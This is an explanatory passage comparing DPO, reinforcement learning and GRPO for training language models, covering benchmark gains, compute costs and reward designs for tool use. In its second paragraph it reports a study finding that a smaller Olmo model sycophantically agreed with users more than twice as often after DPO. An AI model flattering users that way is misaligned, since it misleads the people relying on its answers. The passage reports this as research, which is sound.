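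The developers also ran DPO and reinforcement learning separately from the same 7-billion-parameter SFT model. Its average on ten benchmarks rose from 70.1 to 72.7 with DPO, to 71.9 with reinforcement learning and to 74.1 with both. These are single runs, but they suggest that the methods can complement each other. The developers also found that reinforcement learning took a lot of time and computing power. The full run for the smaller reasoning model took about 15 days at first and six days after they improved the software. Generating outputs used about 14 times as much computing power as training on them.

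Benchmark gains can hide side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the smaller Olmo model sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after DPO as before, and that the rate stayed high after reinforcement learning.

### What developers use now

According to *Olmo 3*, most developers of reasoning models had dropped preference training by late 2025. A common way to train tool use is now SFT followed by GRPO or a similar method. *PRIOR* (November 2026), for example, uses SFT and then 32 GRPO updates to train models to zoom into images and run code. The GRPO reward depends only on the final answer.

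*ToolVision* (2026) uses a more detailed reward to teach a model when tools are worth using. The model gets credit for a correct answer, 0.2 for the right format, and up to 0.5 more for using tools successfully on questions where they help. It loses 0.05 for each call beyond the sixth. A developer can adjust these amounts directly, but with DPO they would have to build new preference pairs to make the same change.

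DPO remains in use where developers want a final stage that takes little compute. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) ends training with SFT and DPO, without reinforcement learning. Its developers added function-calling examples to the SFT data but reused the Olmo 3 preference pairs, so the model trained directly on tool calls only during SFT.
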